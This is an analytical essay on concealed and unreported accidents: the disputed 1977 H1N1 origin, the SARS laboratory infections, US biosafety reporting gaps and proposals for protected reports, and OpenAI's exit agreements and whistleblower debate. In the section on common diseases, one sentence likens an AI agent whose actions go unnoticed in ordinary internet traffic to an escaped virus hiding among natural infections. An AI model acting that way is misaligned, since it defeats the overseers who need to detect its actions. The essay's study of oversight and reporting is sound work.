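Their main argument against a single laboratory accident is that almost identical viruses turned up in three parts of northern China at nearly the same time. But Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, estimated from the genetic differences between samples that the virus had circulated for about a year before anyone detected it. In that time, it could easily have spread from one laboratory to all three places.

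Wertheim's estimate also poses a problem for the vaccine explanation. Burke takes it to mean that the first infections occurred in April or May 1976, only weeks after Ford's announcement, which would have left very little time to organise a large trial in response to the American alarm. The vaccine explanation could still be right, because such estimates are imprecise and Soviet and Chinese scientists had been testing live vaccines long before Fort Dix. Burke also places the origin in or near the port of Tianjin. Wertheim is more cautious, because a year of undetected spread makes the source hard to locate, and the city where the virus was first identified may simply have had a good laboratory.

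Some people have suspected a deliberate release, because the virus mostly infected people of military age and the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme. Rozo and Gronvall could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since experts do not believe the programme seriously pursued influenza. The virus would also have been a poor weapon, because it caused mild disease and spread widely among the Soviet Union's own young people.

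The vaccine explanation has somewhat better support than a simple laboratory accident, though much of that support comes from one later remark by a Chinese virologist. Rozo and Gronvall examined 41 publications on the subject and found that the favoured explanation had changed, partly because of politics. The laboratory-accident explanation became especially popular during the debate over gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Kalyar (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, scored the evidence with a standard checklist and found a high probability of an unnatural origin, consistent with a poorly weakened live vaccine. The checklist makes the judgement more systematic, but Kalyar applied it to the same evidence that others had used.

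Rozo and Gronvall wanted to stop critics of gain-of-function research from citing 1977 as a precedent, and they argued that a laboratory accident was unlikely to have caused a global epidemic. Furmanski, in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* (2015), objected that the virus had come from a microbiology laboratory and been released unintentionally, so it hardly mattered which laboratory was responsible. Rozo and Gronvall answered in their published *Reply* that giving a badly weakened virus to thousands of soldiers is very different from a single escape. The difference matters for deciding which experiments are risky, but it matters much less for the study of hidden accidents, since both events would count as incidents and no institution has ever reported either one.

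### What the authorities said, and what Chu told Palese

In 1978 the WHO considered whether a laboratory accident was responsible and ruled it out because, according to influenza researchers in the Soviet Union and China, the laboratories concerned had either never kept H1N1 or "had not worked with it for a long time". The WHO was relying on scientists whose own laboratories would have been the first to be suspected. The vaccine production in Odessa is hard to reconcile with their assurance, unless the plant was not among the laboratories concerned.

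Rozo and Gronvall's source for their account of the WHO's reasoning is a 1978 paper by Chinese virologists, including Chi-Ming Chu, the leading Chinese expert on influenza. Chu apparently gave a different account in private. In 2004 Peter Palese, one of the three scientists behind the 1978 genetic comparison, attributed the virus to "vaccine trials in the Far East", citing a personal communication from Chu. Palese wrote that these trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

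This is the most specific published statement about the origin, and Burke gives it great weight because both men were eminent. But it is second-hand, it appeared 27 years after the event, and it identifies no institution, date or document. It also does not make clear whether Chu knew of such a trial or was passing on a suspicion, or whether he already believed this when he co-wrote the 1978 paper.

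Nobody has shown that any institution concealed a known accident in 1977. The people running a vaccine trial might never have connected the trial with an epidemic that looked like ordinary influenza, or somebody may have understood what had happened and kept quiet. The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened.

Chinese scientists knew about the virus months before the rest of the world. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* dates the Chinese reports to May 1978, a year after the first isolation. The international health regulations of the time covered only a handful of diseases, such as cholera and smallpox, so China was not required to report influenza, though the delay looks suspicious. Western researchers avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues during the Cold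 War. Since they only suspected a laboratory origin, their silence was not concealment, but it meant that few people pressed for an answer while records and memories were fresh.

### The SARS infections in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

*Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports 17 confirmed infections after the epidemic ended. Six of those infected were laboratory workers, and one of these workers infected another seven people, directly or through others. The remaining four people caught the virus in the community in Guangdong, the southern Chinese province where the epidemic began. So SARS still had a small natural source, but a patient who worked near a virus laboratory and had not been to Guangdong had almost certainly caught it at the laboratory.

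In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore fell ill with SARS after working with West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry. The student did not know that SARS was a possibility. Investigators tested the vials and found SARS virus in the West Nile samples. They also found poor records, missing or defective equipment and problems with the air filters, and concluded that the student had received too little training for a level 3 laboratory. Singapore announced the case in early September, about two weeks after the first symptoms. The authorities identified 84 contacts and quarantined 25 people at home, and nobody else caught the disease. If the student had caught a common respiratory virus from the same vials, doctors would have had little reason to suspect the laboratory.

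In Taipei, the researcher knew what he had been exposed to. He was an army officer at a military medical institute, and in December 2003, while working with SARS virus in its level 4 laboratory, he found a leaking bag of waste. He was hurrying to leave for a conference in Singapore, so he disinfected the spill inadequately and handled the waste without proper protective equipment. He then made the trip, and the authorities later had to trace airline passengers and crew. News reports at the time said that after developing a fever he stayed at home for several days because he feared disgracing himself and his institute. Official counts list either 74 or 95 contacts, none of whom became infected.

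If those reports are right, one person briefly concealed his own infection without being told to. His fear is understandable, because a SARS diagnosis would have forced him to explain the spill. But his employer had also made it easier to stay silent. WHO investigators found that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents and that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours. With a routine form and a less exhausting schedule, the officer might have reported the leak before he became ill, when admitting it would have been much less embarrassing.

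Only the infections in Beijing spread to other people. In March 2004, a graduate student at the National Institute of Virology went into hospital with pneumonia. She worked in the department for diarrhoea viruses and did not handle SARS virus, and nobody has established how she caught it. She infected a nurse and her mother, who had been looking after her. Her mother died, and the nurse infected five more people. Health authorities recognised the outbreak only in April, after the nurse fell ill. A postdoctoral researcher at the institute caught the virus separately that month, bringing the known total to nine. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people.

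Antibody tests in May then revealed that two other students in the same department had caught SARS in February, bringing the total to eleven. According to official reports, one of them had failed to inactivate a virus sample properly and contaminated the electron microscope room, where the other became infected. Both recovered and infected nobody else.

Both students had been in hospital in February, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* infers that the institute may have known about their infections and left them out of the April account. This is possible, but the hospital stays show only that somebody knew the students were ill, and their doctors may never have tested for SARS. Even so, somebody at the institute should have considered SARS, because the institute kept the virus and two students from one department had gone into hospital in the same month.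 If they had, the institute might have found the faulty procedure before the student fell ill in March.

According to news reports from July 2004, the director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the institute, resigned over the outbreak, and the health ministry disciplined several other officials. Such penalties give managers a reason to run safer laboratories, but also a reason not to admit the next accident. This is a good argument for the no-fault reporting system that Rozo and Gronvall recommend, modelled on aviation, although it would still have to allow punishment for serious negligence.

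### Why a common disease hides an escape

A SARS diagnosis in September 2003 was immediately recognizable as unusual because nobody else was known to have the disease. In 1976, doctors had no such reason for alarm when they saw a young man with a fever and a cough, because influenza was common, and H1N1 could apparently spread for a year as if it were ordinary flu. When virologists examined the virus, they could see that the strain was an old one, but by then it had spread too far for anyone to trace the first patients.

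The 1977 strain stood out only because H1N1 had died out in people. If the same accident had released the H3N2 strain that was already circulating, a genetic comparison would have shown nothing unusual, and nobody would be debating its origin now. The record therefore probably includes a larger share of the escapes involving rare or extinct organisms than of those involving common ones, which can go unnoticed among natural infections. An AI agent's actions can go unnoticed in ordinary internet traffic in the same way.

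In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a cattle farm in Surrey, after Britain had been free of it for six years. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a vaccine manufacturer and a research institute on the nearby Pirbright campus were both using it. Investigators found a damaged waste pipe between the two. The evidence that the virus came from the campus is strong, but each facility blamed the other, and it is still not known which one released it.

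Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, occurs naturally in parts of Venezuela and Colombia. A 1995 epidemic there infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory had been using to make diagnostic material, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from the laboratory. Some of them began to doubt this after a nearly identical virus caused outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it. The source of the SARS escapes, which infected 13 people, is well established, but the origin of this much larger epidemic is still uncertain.

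False suspicions of a laboratory escape can also be hard to dispel when similar viruses circulate in nature. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* raised the possibility of a laboratory origin, partly because related strains were used in vaccines for pigs. The WHO rejected the idea. But pigs carry many influenza viruses that nobody has sampled, so a gap in the virus's known ancestry could result from either an escape or too little testing of pigs.

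Good records of exposure can make it possible to trace cases of a common disease to an accident. In April 1955, a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California turned out to contain live virus. Polio was already common, but the patients had received Cutter's vaccine or lived with someone who had, and paralysis typically began in the injected arm. The vaccine came off the market on 27 April, within about two weeks of its first use. A vaccine from another manufacturer, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them stayed hidden from the public and health authorities. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing so few extra cases of a familiar disease.

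### How much scrutiny mattered

Investigators may have found the SARS escapes because they were looking so hard. The epidemic had just ended, hospitals were watching for its return, and relatively few laboratories held the virus. A less notorious organism with no background of natural cases might have escaped unnoticed.

The February infections in Beijing partly support this objection. SARS was just as rare then as in April, yet nobody identified the two students' illness until an outbreak led to wider testing. If the student who fell ill in March had not infected a nurse, those earlier infections might never have been discovered. Other laboratory workers may have had SARS, recovered and infected nobody, so the six known infections are a minimum.

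A later mistake with influenza went unnoticed for more than five months while nobody was looking for it. From October 2004, the College of American Pathologists sent laboratories in 18 countries test kits containing a 1957 pandemic strain of H2N2, a virus that had not circulated in people since 1968. According to CIDRAP's *Pandemic flu virus from 1957 mistakenly sent to labs*, the supplier's paperwork described the strain as benign, and laboratories normally received a current influenza virus in such kits. Workers at a Canadian laboratory identified the strain in late March 2005. After that, nobody could mistake it for a natural strain, and within about three weeks health agencies had told laboratories to destroy the samples.

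So scrutiny explains part of the difference, because it affects whether anyone runs a test, but the natural background affects what a positive result means. More testing in 1976 would probably have revealed the returning H1N1 much earlier, perhaps early enough to find its source. But if a laboratory releases a strain that is already common outside, testing more patients will not help much, because each infection will look natural. Investigators would need the laboratory's records, or someone who worked there and was willing to talk.

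## Unreported incidents in United States laboratories

Federal rules require many American laboratories to report accidents to the government, and journalists can ask public universities for the records. Incidents still go unreported, sometimes for a year or more. The rules cover only some organisms and some employers, and they often let the laboratory decide whether an accident was serious enough to report. People who report an accident can also put their careers or funding at risk.

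Failing to report one laboratory infection can contribute to later ones. Two microbiologists died in 2000 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, in the laboratory. Investigators then searched for similar cases and found 14 unreported laboratory infections, eight of them fatal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, argued in *Biological Laboratories* (2010) that the two microbiologists might have lived if laboratories had shared information about those cases and the safety problems behind them.

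### Who has to report, and what

The strictest duties apply to select agents. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the agriculture department. If a select agent is lost, stolen or released, the laboratory must notify the programme immediately and send a written report within seven days. One worker's exposure can count as a release. But most American laboratories hold no select agents. GAO points out that HIV and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and typhoid are not select agents.

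The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, attaches a separate set of rules, the NIH Guidelines, to its grants. They apply to institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that researchers have altered or built. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published in August, institutions currently have 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses, but must immediately report a clear exposure at biosafety level 2 or even a potential exposure at level 3 or 4. The public can get these reports only by filing a freedom of information request.

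The select agent program and NIH can treat the same accident differently. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) analyses incident data from both. Under the select agent rules as it describes them, a spill in a level 3 laboratory is not reportable if it happened inside a safety cabinet or the worker wore a powered respirator, because nobody was exposed. The same spill is reportable to NIH, but only if the pathogen contains recombinant DNA.

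Some accidents fall outside both systems. Suppose a company with no NIH grant to lose studies an unmodified strain of tuberculosis, which is not a select agent, and an employee drops a flask. If the employee falls ill, a doctor must notify the state health department, and the company may have to record a workplace illness. If the employee stays healthy, the company may not have to report the accident to any federal agency. Gillum, Vogel and Moritz (2021), in *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide*, note that private, corporate and do-it-yourself laboratories face less oversight than funded ones, though many have adopted their own safety practices.

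On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told agencies to write a stricter policy. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy was published in July 2026 and was due to take effect in mid-November. It ends federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates a government board to review proposals that might qualify, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy says only that a working group will explore further action on privately funded work. The order and the policy mostly determine which experiments the government will pay for, so the older rules still apply to accidents during permitted experiments.

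In August 2026, NIH proposed to replace its part of those rules. The draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural disease-causing organisms and toxins as well as modified ones. It would apply to all biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH funding, including experiments NIH didn't fund. It would still not cover companies that take no NIH money. Institutions would have to report any incident at level 3 or 4, any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and any release that might endanger the community. They could handle minor incidents themselves, but would have to post all reports, including those of minor incidents, on a public website. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. As of early December 2026, the old Guidelines still apply.

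### Texas A&M, 2006

On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University leaned into a chamber to disinfect it. Her colleagues had used the chamber to expose mice to a mist of *Brucella*, a livestock bacterium that causes long bouts of fever in people. She fell ill, and in April doctors diagnosed brucellosis. *Brucella* was then a select agent, so the university had to report the infection to CDC immediately, but it did not do so until April 2007.

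By then Edward Hammond had asked for the university's records under Texas law. Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored research on potential biological weapons. In June 2007 he revealed that three other workers had tested positive in 2006 for antibodies to another select agent, the bacterium that causes Q fever, and that the university had not reported those results either. CDC suspended all select agent research at Texas A&M within days. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty the programme had ever imposed.

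A positive antibody test does not prove that somebody was exposed in the laboratory, because antibodies can persist from an old infection, possibly one caught on a farm. The failure to report the *Brucella* infection is much harder to excuse, because a doctor had diagnosed it, people at the university knew about it, and the reporting rule was clear.

A prompt report would have revealed both the infection and the worker's lack of federal clearance to handle *Brucella*. Texas A&M was also bidding to host a new federal laboratory for animal diseases. Both facts gave university officials something to lose by reporting, though it isn't clear that either influenced anyone's decision. The Soviet government was in a similar position after Sverdlovsk, but had far more to lose.

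The fine probably made other universities more careful. In January 2025, however, the government removed the main *Brucella* species from the list of select agents, partly to make research on livestock vaccines easier. If the same infection happened today, the select agent rules would not require a report, and the NIH Guidelines would require one only if the work involved recombinant material.

### CDC, 2014

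CDC enforces the select agent rules, but its own influenza staff did not tell their superiors about a serious accident for more than six weeks. In January 2014, a CDC scientist was growing a mild bird flu virus, H9N2, for an agriculture department laboratory in Athens, Georgia. The culture became contaminated with H5N1, a bird flu that kills chickens quickly and has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. CDC's investigators concluded that the scientist had probably handled both viruses on the same day, and had rushed a procedure, finishing in 51 minutes when it should have taken at least 90.

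Nobody at CDC noticed, and in March the agency shipped the virus to Georgia. Researchers there gave it to chickens, which unexpectedly died. On 23 May they told CDC's influenza staff that the sample contained H5N1. CDC's senior leaders heard on 7 July. The director, Thomas Frieden, learned of the accident two days later and announced it to the press on 11 July.

The contamination went undetected for four months, then unreported inside the agency for another six weeks. According to CDC's investigation, the staff did not think they had to report it because the virus had stayed inside laboratories approved to handle H5N1. This was a bad misjudgement, because a laboratory expecting a mild virus had received a deadly one, and its workers could have been using lighter precautions. But a sincere misreading of the rule explains the delay at least as well as a wish to hide the accident.

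The public learned of the influenza accident within days of Frieden learning of it. He had little choice but to disclose it, because in June the agency had admitted that dozens of its employees might have been exposed to live anthrax, and Congress and the press were already asking about its laboratories. Without that scrutiny, news of the influenza accident might have taken longer to reach him, or the accident might have been recorded only in an internal memo.

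### Wisconsin, 2019

On 9 December 2019, a trainee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was helping with an experiment on ferrets and a laboratory-modified H5N1 virus when the hose carrying filtered air into the hood of the trainee's powered respirator came loose. University officials first told the trainee to quarantine, then ended the quarantine after deciding that the trainee had not been exposed. They informed NIH on 10 February 2020, nine weeks after the accident. The public learned of it in April 2023, when the journalist Alison Young described it in *USA Today*.

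The experiment took place in the laboratory of Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist whose earlier work had helped start the debate over gain-of-function research. His group had shown that a virus carrying an altered H5N1 protein could spread between ferrets through the air. An infection in his laboratory would have caused concern far beyond Wisconsin.

The university and its critics disagree about what counts as a potential exposure. The Guidelines require immediate notice of one at level 3, and a person whose air supply has failed in a room with infected animals seems to qualify. The university argued that the immediate deadline did not apply because its staff had examined the circumstances and found no exposure. Its staff knew the details better than anyone else, and nobody fell ill. But the requirement to report potential exposures means little if a laboratory first decides whether the exposure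 was real. NIH would also want to hear early because it might disagree about the quarantine. Influenza symptoms usually appear within a few days, so by February NIH's opinion could make no practical difference.

The 2026 draft would settle the question by requiring laboratories to report "any incident" at level 3 or 4. Laboratories would then have to file some paperwork about harmless problems, such as loose hoses.

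In all three cases, outsiders could eventually find out because the institution was public. Texas and Wisconsin have records laws that cover their state universities, and CDC answers to Congress. A private university or drug company can decline a request like Hammond's. The best-known American cases therefore come disproportionately from institutions that have to disclose records, which doesn't mean that private laboratories have fewer accidents.

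### What biosafety officers say about silence

The few cases that became public can't show how often reports go missing. Manheim, who found that most biosafety officers saw strong disincentives to report, also asked what happens to the reports that workers do make. In January 2020, he sent 19 main questions to a mailing list of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Sixty-two people replied, and two asked him not to use their answers.

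Of the remaining 60 officers, 58 said that their laboratories required staff to report exposures to at least some pathogens. But 63% said that the reports did not usually leave the institution. Of the 41 officers with a level 3 laboratory, only 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. Reporting near misses was an internal policy for 33 officers and a legal requirement for two. One officer wrote, "We report to whichever entity we MUST report to." Much of the American reporting gap may therefore be legal, as in the hospitals that the health department's inspector general studied.

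Officers named loss of funding most often as a disincentive to reporting, slightly ahead of losing a job. A university scientist typically pays assistants and students from grants that come up for renewal every few years. If an investigation closes the laboratory for months, the experiments stop and the scientist has fewer results to show in the next application. A graduate student who reports a supervisor's accident may risk both the project and the reference letter. A report also often draws attention to a colleague's mistake. The Bulletin's supplement attributes to human error 79.3% of the select agent incidents reported to Congress for 2009 to 2015.

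Funding also gives people a reason to report, because NIH can withdraw it from an institution that breaks the rules. Fifteen officers named legal penalties as a reason that workers come forward, and nine said that monitoring made accidents infeasible to hide. Whether the incentives favor reporting presumably depends on the chance of getting caught. A technician who splashes a common bacterium while alone is very unlikely to be penalized for staying silent. If a worker may have caught a rare and deadly disease, they need treatment, and hospital tests could reveal the accident anyway. This would fit one officer's guess that staff report near misses with select agents far more often than other near misses.

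Besides reputation and privacy, institutions have other reasons to keep reports private. Gillum and colleagues, who work in biosafety and biosecurity, list sensational press coverage and fear of reprisals from a disgruntled employee, a competitor or a foreign state. Some institutions also worry that opponents of genetic engineering or animal experiments will use the reports against them. These fears are understandable. An officer complained to Manheim that outsiders judge an incident without hearing the rest of the story.

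The survey has serious limits beyond its small size and low response rate. Sixteen officers ticked only one box on the questions about motives, perhaps because they didn't realise they could tick more, so the survey may undercount some reasons. Manheim suspects that the laxest laboratories are the least likely to employ an officer who answers such surveys, which would make the results too favourable. But people who were worried about underreporting may have been more willing to reply, which would bias the results the other way, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

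No officer reported having a level 4 laboratory, but the two who oversaw more than 100 people in level 3 laboratories left that question blank, and Manheim thinks they may have done so deliberately. The NIH incident reports for 2004 to 2017 that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists obtained also include none from level 4 laboratories. Outsiders can't tell whether these laboratories had no reportable accidents involving recombinant DNA in those fourteen years or had some and did not report them.

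### What the published counts measure

The most comprehensive recent count of laboratory accidents comes from a search of published scientific literature and official reports by an international team that included the WHO and Chatham House. The review, discussed in the Chatham House paper *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), found 94 reports describing 309 people worldwide with laboratory-acquired infections from 2000 to 2021. It also found 16 escapes of pathogens from containment. Nearly 70% of the known causes were procedural errors, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment.

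That comes to about 14 infections a year worldwide. Earlier surveys had found nearly 4,000 infections up to 1976, but nobody can derive a trend from the two numbers. For the key earlier surveys, researchers also asked laboratory staff directly about unpublished accidents, which was not done for the later review. Laboratories have probably become safer to some extent, since equipment and training have improved. The researchers who conducted the later review thought that the published cases were probably only a tiny fraction of the real total.

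Reports of theft, loss or release of select agents rose sharply as the regulator pressed laboratories to report them. CDC researchers counted 16 reports in 2004, 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. The number of registered laboratories did not grow nearly as fast. Between 2004 and 2010, CDC punished Texas A&M, and the select agent programme told laboratories more precisely which events they had to report. If the true number of reportable events stayed about the same, and laboratories reported all of them in 2010, they had reported only about 6% in 2004. The real share could have been higher, because some events in the 2010 count would not have qualified under the looser understanding of 2004, or lower, if laboratories were still missing some in 2010.

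Most of these events were minor. The programme received 727 reports over the seven years, including 11 laboratory-acquired infections. No one died, and none of the infections spread to other people. Scientific American wrote, in an otherwise critical article about unreported accidents, that in 40 years the United States had not confirmed a single case of a sick scientist infecting the public. Defenders of the laboratories can reasonably conclude that rising counts are good news, since they mean that staff are reporting small problems before they become large ones, and an institution with many reports may be safer than one with none.

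This reply is right about what rising counts mean, and journalists who treat every increase as a wave of accidents mislead their readers. It is less reassuring about unreported incidents. Serious infections are probably more likely to be reported than trivial spills, because the patient needs a doctor, so unreported incidents are probably milder on average. But the unreported *Neisseria* infections included eight deaths. The confirmed absence of spread is also weaker evidence for common diseases, because an escape could be mistaken for a natural infection, as in 1977.

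Canada has a better system for counting incidents. Since December 2015 its public health agency has run a national surveillance scheme for laboratory exposures, and every licensed laboratory must report them without delay. In 2024 the agency received 185 incident reports and confirmed 71 exposure incidents, which affected 132 people (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). One person had a confirmed infection with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two others had suspected infections. Laboratories reported half of the confirmed exposures within five days.

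The Canadian scheme also avoids much of the argument over the Wisconsin case, in which the university decided for itself whether there had been a reportable exposure before it told NIH. Canadian laboratories can report a suspected exposure before it is confirmed. They initially reported 102 exposure incidents in 2024, and the agency later ruled out 31, either because investigation found no exposure or because the rules did not cover the event.

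The number of confirmed exposures in Canadian laboratories has risen sharply from 40 in 2022 (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*). Tran and colleagues suggest that it rose because laboratories had returned to normal work after the COVID-19 pandemic and had become more familiar with the reporting system, which the agency had promoted through webinars, courses and inspections. The 2024 rate of 67.5 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences was not significantly different from the 2016 to 2023 average of 55.5, so there is little evidence that Canadian laboratories became more dangerous.

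In Canada, private businesses averaged 11.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences a year from 2016 to 2023, while academic laboratories and hospitals each averaged about 107. Businesses may do safer work, have fewer people handling pathogens under each licence, or report less. In 2024, private-sector incidents affected an average of four people each, more than in any other sector. This would be expected if companies mainly reported accidents that several employees had witnessed. The difference may also be due to chance, because there were few such incidents. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that more people happened to be working nearby. They acknowledge that underreporting is possible in general but say that its scale cannot be estimated, even with a legal duty to report and nine years of data.

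### GAO's case for protected reports

According to GAO's 2010 report, people know about far more hazards and near misses than regulators hear about. Stricter rules can't easily force people to report these, because often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. GAO studied how aviation, nuclear power and Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals had persuaded workers to report voluntarily, and proposed a similar national system for all biological laboratories.

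The aviation system is the clearest example. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons with the industry, so that others can learn about a confusing procedure, for example, before two aircraft collide. If the violation was unintentional and not a crime, and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty.

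Under GAO's design, a laboratory reporting system would be voluntary and open to every worker. Workers could describe hazards and less serious accidents in their own words, online or by post, to their employer or an outside body. Strong confidentiality rules would protect them, and a national organisation would analyse the reports and share the lessons. Somebody who had nearly caught *Neisseria* could then have warned other laboratories without publishing a journal article or naming the employer.

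GAO also suggested improving the compulsory select agent system by lowering the threshold for reports, so that regulators would learn about the small failures that precede accidents, and by offering limited immunity to those who come forward. The agriculture department accepted all three of GAO's formal recommendations, while the health department, CDC's parent, rejected two and partly accepted the third. Regulators have some reason to hesitate, because immunity could protect a careless laboratory and a large number of trivial reports could make a serious one easier to miss. But immunity would have been useful at Texas A&M, where the legally required report would also have been evidence of a second violation.

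In 2009, members of Congress introduced bills to create a national system for reporting laboratory incidents, but none became law. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) renewed the call for an aviation-style database that would include near misses. A federal advisory board on biosecurity had also recommended one, but the White House guidance that followed left it out. By 2023, nobody had created an anonymous, non-punitive reporting system even for select agents, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023).

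The draft NIH policy relies on publicity, whereas GAO relied on confidentiality. For outsiders, the proposed websites would be much better than freedom of information requests, and they would make it harder for an institution to conceal a known infection for a year. They might also make workers more reluctant to report accidents. A student who scratches a finger in a biosafety level 2 laboratory may keep quiet if an account will appear online, because colleagues in a small department could guess who it was even without a name.

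Institutions can be subject to publicity while their workers are protected. An institution could face penalties for withholding a serious incident, for example, while the worker who disclosed it faced none. Manheim similarly argues that penalties for silence are compatible with not punishing those who report. But an employer can still withhold a promotion or decline to renew a contract without mentioning the accident. One officer in Manheim's survey said that moving from a punitive safety culture to an understanding one had led more people at the institution to report, but that workers were still afraid of losing their jobs.

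## What OpenAI's employees could say, 2024 to 2026

A laboratory worker who keeps quiet about an accident may be protecting a job or a grant, and an AI company's employees may also be protecting equity worth a fortune. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition within a week of the first press report about it, and since January 2026 California law has protected some AI employees who warn the authorities of grave dangers. But around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of an AI incident. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

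### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign both a nondisclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. The first kind forbids a person to reveal certain information, such as how a company trained a model. The second forbids a person to criticise an organisation, even on the basis of public facts. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported OpenAI's terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, including that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that employees were forbidden to say the agreement existed.

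OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a claim on its future profits. These units vested over several years, and an employee who leaves a company normally keeps whatever has vested. But according to documents that Piper published the following week, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Some people had only seven days to decide. The company could also exclude people from the occasional sales in which staff turned units into cash, so a former employee might keep the units but never be able to sell them.

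Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, who had left a year earlier, said he had signed only to keep his equity.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. His signature was on corporate papers from April 2023 that gave the company these powers. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but someone senior had approved the terms. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticise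 them. They still had to keep confidential information secret.

### How an unused threat keeps people quiet

OpenAI may well never have taken back vested equity, as Altman said, but that is weak evidence that the agreements did no harm, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

A hypothetical former engineer holds $1 million in vested units and remembers a near miss that OpenAI never made public. When a journalist calls, the engineer thinks there is only a 2% chance that the company would cancel the units in response, but that is still an expected loss of $20,000, plus legal fees. Speaking would bring the engineer no money. Describing the near miss might also count as criticism, as a disclosure of confidential information, or as neither, and a cautious lawyer would advise silence in all three cases. So the engineer declines to comment, without OpenAI doing anything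 or necessarily learning that the journalist called.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made this worse. Outsiders usually take a former employee's lack of public criticism as mild evidence that the company is behaving well, and they could not discount that evidence properly without knowing that the agreement existed.

American securities regulators have accepted that a confidentiality agreement can do damage through its wording alone. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no case in which the statement had stopped someone from coming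 forward.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's agreements kept a particular AI incident from becoming public. Many of the people who signed probably had nothing alarming to report, and others would have kept quiet anyway out of loyalty or because they wanted another job in the industry. Nobody knows how many had something to report and didn't report it, for much the same reason that nobody can count undetected infections.

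### The right-to-warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

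The signatories asked companies for four commitments, which VentureBeat printed in full. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

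The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who has lost an internal argument may sincerely believe that the channel failed. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They argued for going further than ordinary whistleblower law because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

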